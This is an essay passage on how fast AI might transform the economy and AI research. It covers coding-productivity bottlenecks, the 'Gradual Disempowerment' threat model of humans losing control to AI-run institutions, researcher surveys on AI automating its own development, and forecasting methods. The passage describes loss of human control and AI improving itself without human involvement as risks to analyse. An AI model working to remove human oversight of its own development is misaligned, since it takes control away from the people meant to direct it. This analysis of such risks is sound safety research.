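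Software provides the clearest evidence of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor cite an eightfold rise in lines of code among 100,000 developers, also with a 30% rise in releases. The two reports may describe the same research, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

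The 30% roughly matches the bottleneck model's prediction. Narayanan thinks writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of an engineer's work. If AI made that third eight times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, an engineer could finish about 1.4 times as much work. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.5 times. But the match could be partly luck, because more lines of code don't necessarily mean faster work.

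Better models may still need supervision, because an agent can become more capable without becoming much more reliable. Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks can take over those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time, someone has to check everything it does.

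All this fits the slow view of the economy, but it is weak evidence against a take-off that starts inside AI companies, because we would probably see much the same figures shortly before one.

### Losing influence without a take-off

Slow change gives people time to respond, but they could still lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without a sudden jump in capability, a coup or an AI that plots against anyone.

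They start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can use this dependence to demand better treatment, even where they have few formal rights. As AI replaces them, they lose that bargaining power:

- **The economy.** Wages make up less of total income, so ordinary people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what they want.
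- **Culture.** AI produces more of what people read and watch, and becomes a companion to many of them. The ideas that spread best may no longer be the ones that are good for people.
- **The state.** A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines can afford to ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do.

Each loss makes the others worse. A company with little need for workers can use its wealth to lobby for weaker labour laws, and a state that needs fewer citizens has less reason to resist that lobbying. The people who make these decisions may all be acting sensibly. A manager who refuses to replace staff with cheaper AI may lose customers to one who does, and a general who insists that humans make the decisions may lose to a faster enemy.

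Under the bottleneck model, economic change might not be gradual. In the earlier example, AI does nine of the ten hours of work for almost nothing, so the remaining hour of human work accounts for nearly the whole cost of the product. People who can do that work become more valuable, and their bargaining power could grow for years, but it would collapse if AI learned the last tasks. People who couldn't do those tasks would lose their influence much earlier.

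It is also unclear how much people's political power depends on their work being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite earning enormous sums from oil. It already had strong institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before AI replaces many workers. But Norway still needs its citizens to run the country, and pensioners live among working people who expect to retire one day, so we can't tell from either example what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

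A more optimistic view is that if AI systems do what their users want, people will have excellent advisers to warn them of the danger and help them organise. This would help greatly with problems that people fail to notice. It would help less with competition, because a manager's AI might correctly advise that the firm will fail unless it replaces its staff. To stop the race to replace workers, people would have to agree on rules for everyone and have enough political power to enforce them.

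The owners of AI companies would also still be human, and they could keep considerable influence if the law continued to protect their property. A small class might then rule society, which would be a disaster for most people but wouldn't mean humanity as a whole had lost control. Kulveit and colleagues worry that even this class might not be safe, because it would depend on courts, police and markets that AI increasingly ran.

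In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that many replies only shift the problem to another institution. People who worry about lost wages expect the state to redistribute money. When he asks why the state would do so, they point to voters or public opinion, whose influence AI could also weaken. He is right that an answer has to work for all these institutions at once. But they may weaken at different speeds, and a government that still depended on its voters could protect the other institutions in the meantime.

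Narayanan partly agrees with this argument. He thinks a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian, even if the AI did exactly what its makers intended. But he expects that law, policy and politics can prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that liability law and safety regulation already hold people responsible for many important decisions, and they want to strengthen such rules.

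How long those rules last may depend on how much they slow economic growth. If a country that kept people in charge of its companies grew one percentage point a year more slowly than its rivals, its economy would be about a fifth smaller than theirs after 25 years, assuming they started at the same size. Many voters might accept that. If the difference were ten points, the rivals' economies would each be roughly ten times the size of the country's by then, and it might find it hard to defend itself or keep its rules.

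## How forecasters weigh fast against slow

The faster AI improves, the less time people would have to strengthen their institutions, and well-informed people disagree about how fast it will improve. Most surveys are about when advanced AI will arrive. A few cover when AI will automate AI research, and hardly any cover how fast progress would be afterwards.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 AI researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and interviewed the 25 who agreed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release the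 systems involved, and what could go wrong.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that all but two said automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but the paper makes a weaker claim, that all but two were comfortable discussing an explosion, or at least speculating about one, as a natural consequence of automation. In 16 of the interviews, the researcher also doubted that growth would be explosive, because of technical limits such as a shortage of chips.

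The interviews cover the automation of research and whether it would lead to acceleration, but they provide little evidence about how fast this would happen. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Under that definition, someone who expected the process to take ten years and someone who expected ten weeks could both predict an intelligence explosion.

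Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe.

It's hard to know which group to trust more. Company researchers have seen recent progress firsthand, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. The companies also have investors to impress. Academics face the opposite pressure. One interviewee said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

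Half of the 20 people with a clear view on releases expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons given for secrecy were that a release would help rivals and that chips were scarce. Those who expected a release often cited the companies' need for revenue.

The sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through contacts and recommendations. They also looked for people who disagreed, but 20 out of 25 is still not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe.

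### When advanced AI will arrive

Larger surveys mostly concern when advanced AI will arrive. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the next round, which AI Impacts ran with 1,580 respondents in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Anyone can submit a prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

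| Who answered | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
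| Superforecasters, 2026 | Same as for the experts | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | First general AI system | 2030 |

The panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 depends on the condition in the last column, that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

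Small changes in a question can move the answer by decades. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet in 2024 the researchers put the two milestones 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues also found that the form of the question had a large effect. People asked to name the year when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people asked to estimate the chance for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

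The samples may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But frontier companies publish less than they used to, so a survey of published authors probably includes too few of their staff. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey responded.

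Better surveys of when AGI will arrive still wouldn't show how long a take-off would last. Someone can expect AGI in 2050 and superintelligence within a month of it, or AGI in 2030 and superintelligence decades later.

### When AI will automate research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). He gives a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

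Clark bases this mainly on public tests of research skills. In one, an AI agent has to rerun the code from a published paper and answer questions about the results. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another, agents try to improve small language models through further training. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions trained by professional researchers.

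Clark thinks AI can already automate much, and perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development, but it isn't clear how much of the research it can do. He doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas. But he argues that most progress comes from making a working system bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, so AI may not need such ideas to improve itself. He accepts that progress would then be slower than with a more creative AI. His forecast could therefore come true without a fast take-off.

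The researchers in the 2023 survey expected automation to take much longer. On average, they gave AI an even chance of researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper by about 2042, 19 years after the survey.

A smaller and more recent poll suggests that researchers also disagree about whether AI is already improving itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 about AI that helps create better versions of itself with little human intervention. About 26% said it already existed, another 21% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take three to 25 years. Some of the spread is probably due to different readings of "little human intervention". One researcher might count an agent that runs experiments overnight, while another might require an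 AI that also chooses the experiments.

### How fast progress would be afterwards

In Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), users forecast the time between the first weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In July 2025, the median was 30 months, with a quarter of the probability on about eight months or less and a quarter on more than ten years. The forecast gave a 12% chance of a gap of more than 50 years. By October, the median was 33 months, based on 332 forecasters.

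This is still not a direct forecast of take-off speed, because weak AGI may be well below the level of human experts, and some of the 30 months could pass before the take-off begins. The site's forecasts are also not very consistent with each other. In a mid-2026 copy of its question list, users expected the first general AI system about 38 months after the first weakly general one, which is longer than the earlier median for reaching superintelligence. Different people answer each question, and their answers don't have to agree.

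In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. But he says he doesn't know how fast recursive self-improvement would go, and doesn't think anyone else does. In his view, it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". He forecasts adoption separately, giving only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them.

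### Multiplying the steps

To estimate the chance of a fast take-off, a forecaster multiplies the chances of several steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that AI automates AI research by 2035, a 50% chance that progress then keeps accelerating, and a 40% chance that, if it does, years of progress fit into months. The chance of all three is then 12%. A common mistake is to estimate each step as if it were independent of the others.

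Here is an example of how far wrong that can go, again with illustrative numbers. A forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI research is mostly routine work and that it depends on rare insights:

| Step | If research is mostly routine | If it depends on rare insights | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates research | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Progress accelerates after automation | 90% | 10% | 50% |
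| Acceleration fits years into months | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 36.5% |

Multiplying the three overall figures gives 12.5%, about a third of the correct answer. If AI did automate research, the forecaster would have good reason to think that research was mostly routine, which would raise the chance of acceleration from 50% to 82%. If progress then accelerated, the chance of the last step would rise to 89%.

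The mistake can also make a take-off look too likely. Suppose AI progress depends mainly on chips or mainly on better algorithms, with equal probability. If it depends on chips, companies have a 90% chance of automating research by spending more, but software alone then has only a 10% chance of accelerating progress further. If it depends on algorithms, the two figures swap. Each step has a 50% chance overall, so multiplying them gives 25%, but the chance of both is 9% in either case.

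Combining numbers from different forecasters is riskier still. Multiplying Clark's 60% by Davidson and Houlden's probability of about 60% for three years of progress in one year gives 36%. But Clark forecasts an AI that can build its own successor, whereas Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with a large and very fast automated workforce, which might arrive years later.

Surveys could avoid some of these problems by asking for conditional forecasts. METR (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate given hypothetical results. Eighteen people are too few to represent the field, but conditional forecasts are the right numbers to multiply.

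### Track records

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example from late 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

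That error is less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. According to a note below the results, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those models had solved together. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

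It happened again during the 2026 survey. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. AI could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

Forecasts of advanced AI have moved earlier too. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. If forecasters had already allowed for the progress they could foresee, you would expect some of these revisions to move the date later. But there are only four surveys, and the largest revision followed the release of ChatGPT.

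Some people who expected rapid change have overestimated its speed. Progress in 2025, for example, ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The expert panel underestimated recent progress, so the actual pace seems to lie between the panel's forecast and that scenario.

Neither error is much evidence about the speed of a take-off, because both concern a period in which people directed the research while companies kept adding chips and staff. That speed depends on what would happen after AI replaced the people. Someone who underestimated benchmark scores should probably expect automated research sooner. But if each improvement then took longer than the last, the acceleration would fade whether it began in 2028 or 2045.

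*AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. This error is closer to evidence about take-off speed, because it concerns the strength of the feedback loop. But any speed-up at that time came from people using weak assistants, and a workforce of automated researchers might behave very differently.

Automating AI research earlier could make take-off faster or slower. A company that did so in 2028 would have fewer chips for its AI researchers than one that did so in 2045, but more easy ideas left to find.
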